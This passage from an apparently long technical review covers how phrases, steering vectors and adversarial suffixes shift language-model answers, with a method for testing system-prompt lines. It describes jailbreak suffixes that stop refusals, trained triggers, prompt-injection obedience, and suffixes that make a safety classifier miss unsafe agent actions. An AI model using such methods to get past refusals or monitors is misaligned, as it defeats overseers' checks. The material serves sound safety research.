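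The suffixes carried over well to new prompts and to models of similar size, but less well to larger ones. In another version, GPT-5.5 rewrote the Gemma suffix into readable text halfway through the search. The resulting suffix worked on 97% of new prompts, and Gemma-2-9B answered all 30 in German. But a readable suffix may simply ask for German, and most models would comply with that request, so this improvement is weak evidence that models share internal directions.

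To go in the reverse direction, from suffixes to a steering vector, Akar ran Gemma-2-2B with and without each of the 30 single-prompt suffixes and averaged the differences in activations. Adding this average as a steering vector, at the same strength as the original vector, made the model answer 80% of the prompts in German without any suffix. Anyone with access to the model's weights could use the same subtraction to turn any suspicious phrase into a vector.

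Text and steering vectors are therefore interchangeable to a useful degree, at least for this behaviour, but the match is never exact. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector almost surely creates an internal state that no prompt can produce. A model accepts a limited number of prompts, and each produces one vector at a given layer and position. These vectors are scattered points in a continuous space, and a steering vector moves the state from one of them to somewhere between them. Even a steering vector designed to reproduce another prompt's state at one token almost surely fails to do so at the next.

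The theorem concerns exact equality, and a model can give the same answer from slightly different states, as it did with Akar's suffixes. The theorem still matters for risk assessment, because a vector that strongly changes a model's behaviour doesn't show that some text can do the same. Akar's results also suggest a gap between what vectors and text can do. At half the steering strength, a search that could use any numbers as embeddings got German answers from Gemma-2-2B 97% of the time, compared with 53% for a search limited to real tokens. When Akar replaced each free embedding with the nearest real token, none of the answers were in German.

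The experiment used small models and 30 test prompts, mostly with one run per setting. Akar warns that success depends heavily on the behaviour. Answering in German is also easy to request in a few words, so tendencies that are difficult to describe could be harder to reproduce.

### Token entanglement

On the latent-concept account, a phrase should shift answers in ways that fit the kind of speaker it suggests, but some shifts don't fit. Researchers discovered these through subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on number sequences from another model that prefers owls also comes to prefer owls, although the training data contains only numbers.

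Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose one explanation, token entanglement, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its running vector has only thousands of numbers, so the tokens' output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Suppose a prompt adds $c\,u_{\text{owl}}$ to the final vector, where $u_{\text{owl}}$ is the output vector for "owl" and $c$ is positive. The score of any other token $t$ then changes by $c\,(u_t \cdot u_{\text{owl}})$. A number token whose output vector happens to point in a similar direction becomes more likely along with "owl".

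To find such pairs, Zur and colleagues instructed Qwen-2.5 7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and checked which numbers had become more likely, even if they remained far less likely than the top answer. In the reverse test, a system prompt telling the model that it loves the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals. The effect was much weaker for owls, where the number 087 moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers.

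This test shows that an apparently irrelevant word in a system prompt can strongly change an answer, but not that overlapping output vectors cause the change. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the original training effect depends on a small set of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers, and doesn't need entanglement across the vocabulary. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of both the teaching and the learning model, which would weaken the transfer if it relied on meaningful associations such as cats and nine lives. The transfer instead became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Accidental connections therefore seem to play a part, though both studies concern training rather than prompts.

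Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also appears to matter. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) told two versions of Llama-3.2-1B that they loved various numbers, and compared each animal's probability with its probability after an empty prompt. At least one number raised the probability for 18 of 20 animals in the tuned version, but for only one animal in the untuned version. The two versions had nearly identical output vectors, with a correlation of 0.979, so overlap between output vectors can't fully explain the effect.

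Chauhan and Shah call this evidence suggestive. An untuned model may not treat "you love" as an instruction. They propose repeating the test with a neutral statement of the number, which would help separate a general tendency to follow instructions from an effect specific to preferences. The empty prompt is also a poor baseline, because any added text could change the odds of naming an animal. Their results come from one model with a billion parameters.

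### Swapping the state between two prompts

In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested the overlap explanation on larger models, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. Each system prompt told the model that it loved a number. The conversation ended with an unfinished reply that lacked only the name of a favourite animal.

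The similarity between a number's output vector and an animal's only weakly predicted how much the number raised that animal's probability. The correlation averaged 0.188 in the 8B model and 0.108 in the 70B model, and it was lower in the larger model for 14 of the 18 animals. If overlap were the main cause, the numbers most similar to an animal should raise its probability most.

Velmurugan then tested where in the network the number's influence sits, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the number, a donor and a recipient. Partway through the layers, the test replaced the recipient's running vector at the last position with the donor's. It left the recipient's text and other vectors unchanged and ran the remaining layers as usual. A regression over 128 pairs of numbers, swapped in both directions, estimated how closely the final animal scores followed the donor's, where 0 means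 the swap had no effect and 1 means the scores followed the donor's fully.

| Depth of the swap | Donor control, 8B | Donor control, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| About 90% | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| About 97% | 0.974 | 0.984 |

Halfway through the 8B model, replacing the vector at the last position had little effect, because later layers could still collect the recipient's number from its own tokens through attention. At the same relative depth in the 70B model, most of the influence had already reached the last position. The difference had the same direction for all 18 animals and remained when both models had eight layers left, with values of 0.592 and 0.948.

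Reading the vectors alone would not have revealed this. Velmurugan also applied the model's output vectors to the intermediate states to see how well they predicted the final animal scores. On a summary measure across all depths, the two models scored 0.259 and 0.269, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Two small Qwen3 models showed no positive association between animals and numbers. These models split a number into separate digits, so Velmurugan scored each number by multiplying the probabilities of its digits. For three-digit numbers, the correlation between the animal's effect on the number and the number's effect on the animal was about −0.05 in both models. This is consistent with the example of 23 and the cat, because a correlation over a thousand numbers can be near zero even if a few pairs are strongly linked. Zur and colleagues looked for the strongest numbers for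 each animal, and they used a larger and older Qwen model.

The comparison between sizes uses only one pair of Llama models, so it doesn't establish a trend. The swap replaces the entire vector, so it shows when that vector controls the answer, but not which of its components matter or how earlier layers produced them.

### Where obedience to an injected instruction becomes visible

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to study instructions that conflict with a system prompt. The researchers told five models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to act as a customer-service assistant that discussed only its company's products. The 300 test messages included open and disguised attempts to override this role, as well as harmless questions.

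For each layer, the researchers averaged the vectors at the last token of the prompt over runs in which the model had kept to its role. They then replaced the corresponding vector with this average in runs in which the model had obeyed the injected instruction, and counted how often it now refused. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the replacement had little effect up to layer 18 but reversed 92% of cases at layer 24. Across the models and conditions tested in this company setting, the peak reversal rate ranged from 77% to 92% and always occurred in roughly the last 40% of the layers.

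Any large disturbance might stop a model from obeying, so Wen and colleagues selected prompts that sometimes led to obedience and sometimes to refusal. At layer 24, the average from refusing runs raised the refusal rate on these prompts from 57% to 93%. The average from obeying runs left it at 54%, and random noise of the same size lowered it to 15%.

The results show that layer 24 is a good place to intervene, but they don't support the title's suggestion that the model makes its decision there. Replacing only what attention added at layer 24 reversed 21% of cases, and so did replacing only what the MLP added. Most of the relevant information was therefore already in the running vector when it reached that layer, much of it computed by earlier layers.

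The reversal rate also depends heavily on the test. On injections with more varied wording from two public collections, it peaked at 12%, again at layer 24, compared with 1% for random noise. On a set of instructions hidden inside retrieved text, the average from that set's own refusals did no better than noise. But in a separate pilot with 44 such cases, an average from open attacks reversed 95% of them.

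The effect was much weaker in other models and settings. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B peaked at 21%, probably because the decision to obey was spread over the reasoning text. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, reached 6%, compared with 4% for noise. In simulated agent tasks, no single replacement had more effect than noise. People now use many of the strongest models under these conditions, so monitoring one late layer may not be enough.

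Instruction tuning had a different effect here than in the number experiments. It reduced the share of injections that Qwen3-4B followed from 65% to 28%. A simple classifier could recognise an injection from the first layer's activations equally well before and after tuning, so recognising an injection and resisting it are separate abilities.

### What intervention establishes

The firmest evidence comes from changing something and observing the result. Adding a number to a system prompt changes a model's favourite animal, adding a vector changes the language of the reply, and swapping a late state changes the answer. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the path between context and answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B an animal preference by training it on number lists, and stored what it learned in a removable set of extra weights. Every training conversation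 began with the model's default system prompt. Switching on the extra weights only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt reproduced most of the preference, and switching them on everywhere except that word removed it.

They also copied early-layer signals from the trained model into an untrained one. The preference reappeared when they inserted the signals at many positions in the context, but not when they inserted them at the last token before the reply. The signals apparently have to pass through attention, as information from an earlier phrase must when it affects an answer.

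The proposed explanations for these effects are less certain. The link between overlapping output vectors and animal preferences is a correlation, and a weak one in the larger Llama model. The classifier recognises injections from the first layer, but replacing the early vectors barely changed the model's behaviour, so the classifier shows only that the information is present. Even in Akar's experiment, it isn't clear that matching the vector's activations makes a suffix work, because the readable suffixes produced more German than the unreadable ones without ending noticeably closer to the target.

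Interventions can also mislead, because they may put the network in a state that no prompt produces, and it might react to that state in ways it never would to text. The average of many refusing runs is probably such a state, and Velmurugan notes the same risk when a donor's vector is placed among a recipient's. None of these experiments traced how an everyday phrase, such as "better safe than sorry", affects advice on an unrelated subject. They studied animals, German and obedience, where the effect is large or easy to score. The most direct intervention on an ordinary line in a system prompt is to remove it and ask the same questions again, which can show that the line changes the answers even if nobody knows how.

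## Measuring whether a phrase shifts answers across topics

You can test whether a line in a system prompt changes a model's answers by removing the line and asking the same questions again. But the answers vary even when the context stays the same, and almost any added text alters them a little, so a good test separates the line's effect from these two sources of variation. Suppose the owner of the kitchen shop wants to know whether "better safe than sorry", in the sentence about hot pans, changes what the assistant tells customers about anything else.

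### The test, step by step

1. Choose questions on many topics that the phrase does not mention, such as insurance, savings, travel and medical check-ups. Most should be questions on which the model wavers, because a small shift barely shows in an answer it gives 99% of the time. Add a few that the suspected concept should not affect, such as the capital of France. Write down the expected direction for each question before running anything.
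2. Ask every question with the phrase in the context and without it. Start a new conversation each time, and keep the rest of the context, the model version and the settings the same.
3. Run the same questions with control phrases. A neutral phrase of equal length in the same position shows how much any added text would change the answers. Paraphrases of the suspect phrase show whether the effect depends on its exact words.
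4. Collect several answers to each question under each condition.
5. For each question, subtract the share of yes answers without the phrase from the share with it. The average of these differences is the shift. Compare it with the shift that the neutral phrase produces.
6. Correct the result for the number of phrases and outcomes tested.

Asking the same questions in both conditions, which statisticians call pairing, removes differences in difficulty between question sets. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this helps on a programming test with 164 questions, for models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, and with one answer per question, two models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over repeated answers together lower it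 to between 2 and 4. The same calculation applies when comparing one model with and without a phrase.

A tester can also estimate noise by comparing the baseline with itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had each version of a model answer every question twice, then compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different versions. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On a set of 180 questions, the noise was typically about 3 points.

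### A worked interval

Suppose the tester asks 200 questions and collects 20 answers to each under both conditions, or 8,000 answers in all. The yes rate rises from 40% to 46%, a shift of 6 points, or +0.25 in log odds. The differences for the individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average is then:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.0141$$

The 95% interval is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.0141, or about 3.2 to 8.8 points.

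This calculation treats the questions as independent. Test writers often produce them from templates, though, and ten versions of "Should I insure my …?" give less information than ten unrelated questions. If the 200 questions come from 20 templates with $m = 10$ questions each, and the differences within a template have a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the standard error grows:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{templates}} = \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho} = 0.0141 \times \sqrt{3.7} = 0.0272$$

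The interval widens to about 0.7–11.3 points, as if the tester had asked only 54 independent questions. Kaplan's test asked each question in six paraphrases, and a similar correlation among the paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses a bootstrap that draws whole groups of related questions, so the tester doesn't need to know the correlation in advance. If the questions come from 20 templates, the program draws 20 templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average shift. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. Repeated answers to one question also belong in the same group.

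Step 4 matters because the standard deviation of 0.20 includes the randomness of the answers. If every question has a yes rate near 40%, random variation in 20 answers per condition contributes a standard deviation of 0.16, and variation in the phrase's true effect between questions contributes 0.125. The squares of these two add up to the square of the total. With only one answer per condition, the total would be 0.71 and the interval would extend almost 10 points either side of the estimate, too wide to detect a shift of 6 points. With unlimited answers, it would still extend 1.7 points either side, and only more questions could narrow it further.

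In a million conversations that each contain one such question, a shift of 6 points means 60,000 more yes answers. The range is 32,000 to 88,000 using the first interval and 7,000 to 113,000 using the second. These estimates depend on customers asking questions like those in the test. If only one conversation in ten contains such a question, the estimate falls to 6,000.

### Several tests, and tests that find nothing

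A tester who checks 20 phrases independently at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant, even if none has any effect. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the example with templates, chance alone would produce a shift of at least 6 points in either direction about 2.7% of the time. That result is significant if the tester tried one phrase, but not if they tried two, which lowers the threshold to 2.5%.

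Holm's method is slightly less strict. With 20 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among all reported findings, which suits a broad search. *evalci* applies either method to every comparison, including those the tester might prefer not to report. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired comparison from two models to any number. This may also help in tests with many phrases, since a tester could treat each phrase as a separate model.

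Picking the largest effect from a first round also exaggerates its size. Kaplan chose one kind of behaviour for further study because it had dropped by about 18 points in a preliminary run. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points.

When a test finds no shift, the tester should report how large a shift it could have missed. The smallest shift that a test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. This is 4.0 points for the independent questions above and 7.6 points for those from templates. The test with template questions would therefore miss a true shift of 6 points about four times in ten. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

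Kaplan gives such a bound for an experiment in which the context of Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, contained 100 medical questions with harmful answers, written as if the model had given them. The test questions asked whether the model would accept more resources or influence than its task required. Compared with 100 correct answers, the harmful ones changed the share of acceptable replies by less than one percentage point, and the 90% interval stayed within 2.5 percentage points of zero. This contrasts with the finding that harmful answers can spread to other subjects when the prompt presents them as behaviour to continue.

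However, Kaplan ran this experiment only with the model's reasoning mode on. In a separate experiment, Kaplan trained the same model on medical advice, three quarters of which was harmful. Its answers to the questions about resources then shifted by about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with reasoning off. A deployer that sometimes turns reasoning off to save money therefore needs to test both settings.

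### Whether more exposure means a larger shift

Unlike a line in a system prompt, conversations and memories grow. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a longer history produces a larger shift. Twelve models answered yes/no questions about code, forum comments and meals, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. They judged each of 63 test items in a fresh conversation and also after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or balanced. With ten repetitions per condition, the experiment took 84,088 calls.

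The history shifted the score by about five points on average. The standardised effect, which is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, was −0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to −0.13 when whole items are resampled. The effect was −0.36 for items on which a model was most uncertain at baseline and −0.15 for items it always answered the same way. A constant shift in log odds would produce a similar pattern, because it changes probabilities near 50% the most. The shift was about the same after 5 turns as after 50.

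The direction of the effect is less clear. Temkit describes it as a drift towards "no", but the score is the change in the probability of a target answer, and the target varied. It was "no" after mostly negative and balanced histories, where the average scores were −0.113 and −0.101, and "yes" after mostly positive ones, where the average was +0.053. The five-point average combines these scores despite their different targets. By this definition, all three kinds of history made "yes" more likely, by about 11, 10 and 5 points. The token probabilities of two models on the code items also moved towards "yes" after both kinds of one-sided history. The data show that earlier judgements affect later ones, but not that models follow the majority.

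A control experiment on the code items supports this reading. Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgements with 50 factual questions and answers. The size of the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B, so most of it came from the presence of earlier judgements, even balanced ones. A tester who compared a one-sided history only with an empty one would have attributed the whole shift to the slant.

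This curve is flat, while the one Bigelow and colleagues found for personas is S-shaped, but differences in experimental design could explain this. Every example in the persona contexts was evidence for the same unlikely persona, whereas Temkit's histories contained correct judgements of clear cases. A strict reviewer and a lenient one would both reject code with an obvious security hole, so fifty such rejections provide little evidence about which kind of reviewer the model should imitate.

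The two experiments also cover different parts of the curve. Temkit tested nothing between an empty history and 5 turns, so any rise could have ended before the fifth turn. Bigelow and colleagues found that the curve can level off sooner for concepts a model already considers fairly likely. Averaging can also hide growth. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probability of "yes" on the code items still rose between 5 and 50 turns, by 4 points after mostly negative histories and 13 after mostly positive ones. A tester should therefore try several amounts of exposure, starting with one turn or one occurrence of the phrase.

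Temkit also reports that the position of the one-sided turns doesn't matter, but its experiment can't show whether it does, because those turns may have had no effect in any position. In two models, average scores were between −0.36 and −0.39 whether five mostly negative turns were at the start, at the end or spread across a 50-turn history. The other 45 turns were balanced judgements, and 50 balanced turns alone had given an average of about −0.38 in the same models.

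### Stated views and actions

An assistant that can use tools may change its actions without changing its stated views, or the reverse. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their views and gave them tasks in which each choice implied a position. The models then debated, read long texts or did their own research before answering the same questions and repeating the tasks.

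The debates, between two models, concerned moral dilemmas and safety questions. The reading consisted of up to 80,000 words of political material, followed by survey questions on topics such as gun control. The table gives the share of responses that changed:

| Model and activity | Stated views | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
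| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5, own research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

A test of stated views alone would have ranked Gemini just below GPT-5 after reading, although Gemini's actions changed more than twice as often. These percentages are not comparable with the 6-point shift in the worked example because they count changes in either direction, including those that would have occurred if the researchers had only asked again. The headline results don't include how often answers change when a question is only repeated. The debates also covered the same questions the models answered afterwards, so the results are weak evidence for effects on unrelated topics.

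Whether the effect grew with exposure depended on the outcome measured. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, stated views changed early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew. To test the effect of reading, Geng and colleagues compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of text. Conservative texts generally had a larger effect as they got longer, whereas progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all.

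To test whether text can shift answers on topics it doesn't mention, the researchers removed the 200 sentences most similar in meaning to each survey topic. On a selected set of topics, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases when given the remaining conservative text, the same share as with the full texts. This suggests that the rest of the text can shift answers, though the figure comes from only about 30 cases and the similarity measure may have missed relevant sentences.

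### Whether a result carries over to another model or prompt

If a phrase had the same effect in every model, we would only need to measure it once. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the effect of a description of a person in one model predicts its effect in others. Their prompts varied one of 57 attributes at a time, such as tolerance for risk. For each question, they measured how much this changed the log odds of one answer over the other.

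They studied seven families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with a version before and after further training. Using 181 questions, they estimated a multiplier for how much the further training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect in each of three kinds of task. They then used these multipliers to predict the effects on 45 new questions. In two families, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, predictions were significantly better with separate multipliers than with a single multiplier for all attributes, although the improvement was small.

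Multipliers from another family usually made the predictions worse. Even after the researchers adjusted for overall strength, these multipliers did worse than the target model's own single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. The researchers also predicted one model's effects directly from another's. The median score was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no effect. Predictions made by scaling the effects in a model's own earlier version scored between 0.62 and 0.79. A result from one model is therefore a useful hint about another, but it can't replace measuring the other model directly.

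Rewording the prompt caused similar problems. New multipliers then predicted better than the old ones in all six families tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old pattern often remained useful.

The surrounding text had an even larger effect. When Zhou and colleagues inserted an attribute into a full description of a person, the attribute kept only 2 to 10% of its original effect in models without further training. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computation, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A phrase tested alone may still look much stronger than it is in a long system prompt, so the shop should test its line inside the complete prompt, on the model it uses.

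### Searching for shifts nobody thought to test

The procedure so far finds only shifts in outcomes the tester chose to measure, but even a one-word instruction can cause many others. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told eight models to be, for example, friendly, expert or curious. A judge model compared each reply with one written without the instruction and, for each of 13 qualities, chose the reply that showed it better. In 55.8% of the pairings of an instruction with a quality it didn't name, the judge's choices were at least 10 points away from an even split and the difference remained significant after Holm's correction. In everyday conversation, asking for friendly replies made them less professional in six of the eight models.

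Such a grid still limits the search to a list of known qualities. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that proposes the differences itself. To test a phrase, it would compare the model with and without the phrase as follows:

1. The pipeline groups a large collection of prompts by topic and collects a reply to each prompt from both versions.
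2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes how the two versions differ.
3. Another language model receives this description and new replies from the same group, without knowing which version wrote them. It scores how well each reply matches the description of either version.
4. If the scores separate the versions better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the pipeline keeps the description.
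5. A final step merges overlapping descriptions and summarises the recurring themes.

Pope and colleagues tested the pipeline on a small Gemini model whose prompts included an added instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran the search four times for each persona. In every run, at least one group of prompts about a different persona led to a correct description of the hidden one, and on average 65% of these groups did. The instruction stated the persona openly, so a stray phrase would probably be harder to detect.

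Searching free text can also reveal changes that yes/no questions miss. After the researchers edited a few facts in a model's weights, its yes/no answers to a standard set of persona questions barely changed. Using the pipeline, they found that the model's longer replies often drifted to politics in Albania or the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned that region.

The search costs about $0.09 per description, so 135 groups of prompts cost roughly $12. Its findings depend heavily on the prompts. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the pipeline confirmed none of 135 descriptions on persona prompts, but about 10 of 50 on prompts that asked the model to complete factual text. A confirmed description also tends to combine several differences, and the blind test shows only that the whole description helps tell the versions apart. The tester should therefore treat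 the description as a hypothesis and test each part on new questions.

### Errors that produce false findings

Several errors can create a shift that isn't there or hide a real one:

| Error | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The two conditions run on different servers or model versions | Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points between servers running the same model | Alternate the conditions on one server and record the exact version |
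| The program saves some answers twice | A restart error left 2,186 duplicates in Temkit's data, and the choice of copy decided whether one model's shift was significant | Give each planned answer a unique label and check for repeats |
| A judge model prefers longer replies or the one it sees first | Cho and colleagues matched reply lengths and randomised the order | Do the same, and check some of the judgements by hand |
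| The test reads only the first token | Zhou and colleagues warn that its probabilities can differ from the written answer | Compare a sample with full replies |
| Opposite shifts cancel out | In an early run by Kaplan, the overall score stayed level while two of seven traits shifted | Report each topic separately as well as the average |

Answer parsing, in which a program sorts free-text replies into yes and no, can bias the measured effect. Temkit's first program had broader patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first. A balanced version changed 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes" and moved the standardised effect from −0.14 to −0.17. The balanced version still couldn't classify 7% of the replies, many of which began with phrases such as "This depends on". If all of these had counted against the finding, the effect would have shrunk from −0.17 to −0.025. A cautious phrase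 may also make a model hedge more often, and a tester who discards hedged replies would miss that effect. It is safer to count them as a third kind of answer and report their rate under each condition.

The wording of the questions can also mislead. In the worked example, the rise from 40% to 46% could mean that the phrase made the assistant more cautious, or just more inclined to agree. To tell which, the tester can make "no" the cautious answer to half the questions, as in the persona questionnaires. One such question is "Can I skip the extended warranty?" A more cautious assistant would say yes to these questions less often, and a more agreeable one would say yes more often.

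## Phrases given their power by search or by training

An everyday phrase such as "better safe than sorry" affects a model through what the model has learned from ordinary text. Other phrases have effects that their meaning doesn't explain, because someone deliberately produced those effects. Researchers call such a phrase a trigger. An attacker can search for a phrase that already has the desired effect on an unchanged model, or choose a phrase and train the model to react to it, for example by slipping documents into its training data. Training can also create such a reaction by accident, as OpenAI discovered when its models kept mentioning goblins.

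A phrase found by search affects the model only while it is in the context, so a defender can end the effect by deleting it. A trained reaction is stored in the model's weights, and ordinary text can trigger it.

### One phrase for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, treated the search as an optimisation problem. They used a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the answer the searcher wants, and looked for the phrase with the lowest average loss over many inputs. With $s$ for the phrase, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the inputs and $y^*$ for the wanted answer:

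$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(y^* \mid s, x_i)$$

The phrase works on inputs the search never used because the search optimizes an average over $n$ inputs. A phrase that exploits an oddity of one input lowers only one of the $n$ terms. To lower most of them, it has to exploit something the inputs share or a general tendency of the model, and either will also be present with new inputs of the same kind.

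Short phrases also leave little room for memorising particular inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ phrases of three tokens. If the $n$ inputs are a random sample, a standard statistical bound holds for all these phrases at once with 95% confidence. It limits how far a phrase's success rate on new inputs can fall below its rate on the sample:

$$\text{drop} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(50{,}000^3) + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

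For 1,000 inputs, the drop is at most 13 percentage points. For ten inputs, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it does not limit the drop. A phrase that generalises from ten inputs must therefore be exploiting a very general weakness.

Wallace and colleagues tested the idea on the small models of the time. In one task, from the SNLI dataset, a model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, adding one word to it cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. One of the three models was not used in the search for the word, and its accuracy collapsed too. On film reviews, three added words lowered a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A six-token phrase made the smallest version of GPT-2 write explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, and a version three times as large did so 58% of the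 time.

### Competing explanations

Wallace and colleagues traced much of the SNLI result to the training data. Some words in the dataset appear mostly with one label, and the search had found such words. Words chosen from these statistics alone pushed one model's accuracy on the same pairs below 4%. This resembles the latent-concept account, with a single word as overwhelming evidence for an answer.

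The explanation worked less well for models that answer questions about a paragraph, where phrases built from word statistics did little better than inserting the wanted answer alone. These models relied heavily on matching the type of answer to the question word. When the researchers cut each question down to "who", "when" or "where", their triggers succeeded every time.

Word statistics don't easily explain why many triggers look like gibberish. In *Why Do Universal Adversarial Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) suggest that such a string approximates, in the model's internal space, the meaning of the texts it was intended to produce. Their evidence comes only from the smallest GPT-2 model.

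Later work concentrates on suffixes, strings added after a harmful request to stop a model from refusing it. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, collected 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They also used harmful and harmless requests to compute a refusal direction, a steering vector for refusal. Suffixes that pushed the activations further away from this direction worked on more requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one also worked on the other.

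Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied how the suffix affects the answer. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens just before the reply, nearly all of 1,000 previously successful attacks on Gemma-2-2B failed. Copying what attention had delivered to those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The suffixes that worked on the most requests also dominated attention most strongly, and weakening this dominance at least halved the success rate with little loss of usefulness.

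The two findings are compatible. Attention carries more information from the suffix to the last tokens and less from the request, which moves the activations away from refusal. But neither experiment tested ordinary steering. Refusal is a single behaviour with a known direction, while a change in advice about warranties may depend on many weaker directions.

### Searched phrases on newer models

A phrase that works on many inputs doesn't necessarily work on many models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found that such phrases transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. Models trained only to imitate good answers were highly vulnerable, while those trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to break, even when the search for a phrase ran on the model itself.

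More recent figures vary just as widely. In *AnchorRep* (2026), suffixes found for one harmful request worked on other requests 51.3% of the time in a Mistral model, and a defence that changes the model's internal representations reduced this to 1.8%. In Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, the rate was below 1% without any defence. But Ball and colleagues chose the larger Vicuna-13B as an example of an easily jailbroken model, so a result for one version and set-up is weak evidence about another.

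The measured success rate also depends on how successes are counted. Akar, whose suffixes made models answer in German, also searched for one suffix that would stop Gemma-2-2B from refusing. On 22 new requests, the usual refusal phrases disappeared from 63.6% of the replies, but a classifier labeled only 31.8% of all the replies as compliant. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the suffix produced no compliance, even for the requests used in the search.

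Suffixes found by search can affect more than refusals. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) report in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* that suffixes of 4 to 10 tokens lower the accuracy of three small models on tasks from judging film reviews to commonsense reasoning, including in models not used for the search.

Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe, returns only the probabilities of fixed answers, such as yes and no, instead of text. Developers use it to sort documents and to check whether an AI agent's actions are safe. It receives the developer's question and the outside document in separate fields. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) first tried common prompt injections, none of which changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. They then searched for suffixes that turn a correct "yes" into "no" without naming the subject of the question. For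 each of ten text datasets, they found one suffix using only ten documents. These suffixes flipped the answers for 43% of unseen documents, with rates from 10% to 67% across the datasets, while a neutral note flipped none.

One suffix, found with a question about computer science papers, also flipped Jev's answers on 90 to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, which came with different questions, such as whether a news story was about sport. The search always targeted the answer "no", so the suffix may push Jev towards "no" whatever the question is. Even then, a safety check that blocks an action only on a particular answer would be vulnerable. On one set of agent records, a suffix hidden in a tool's output made Jev miss 30% of the unsafe records.

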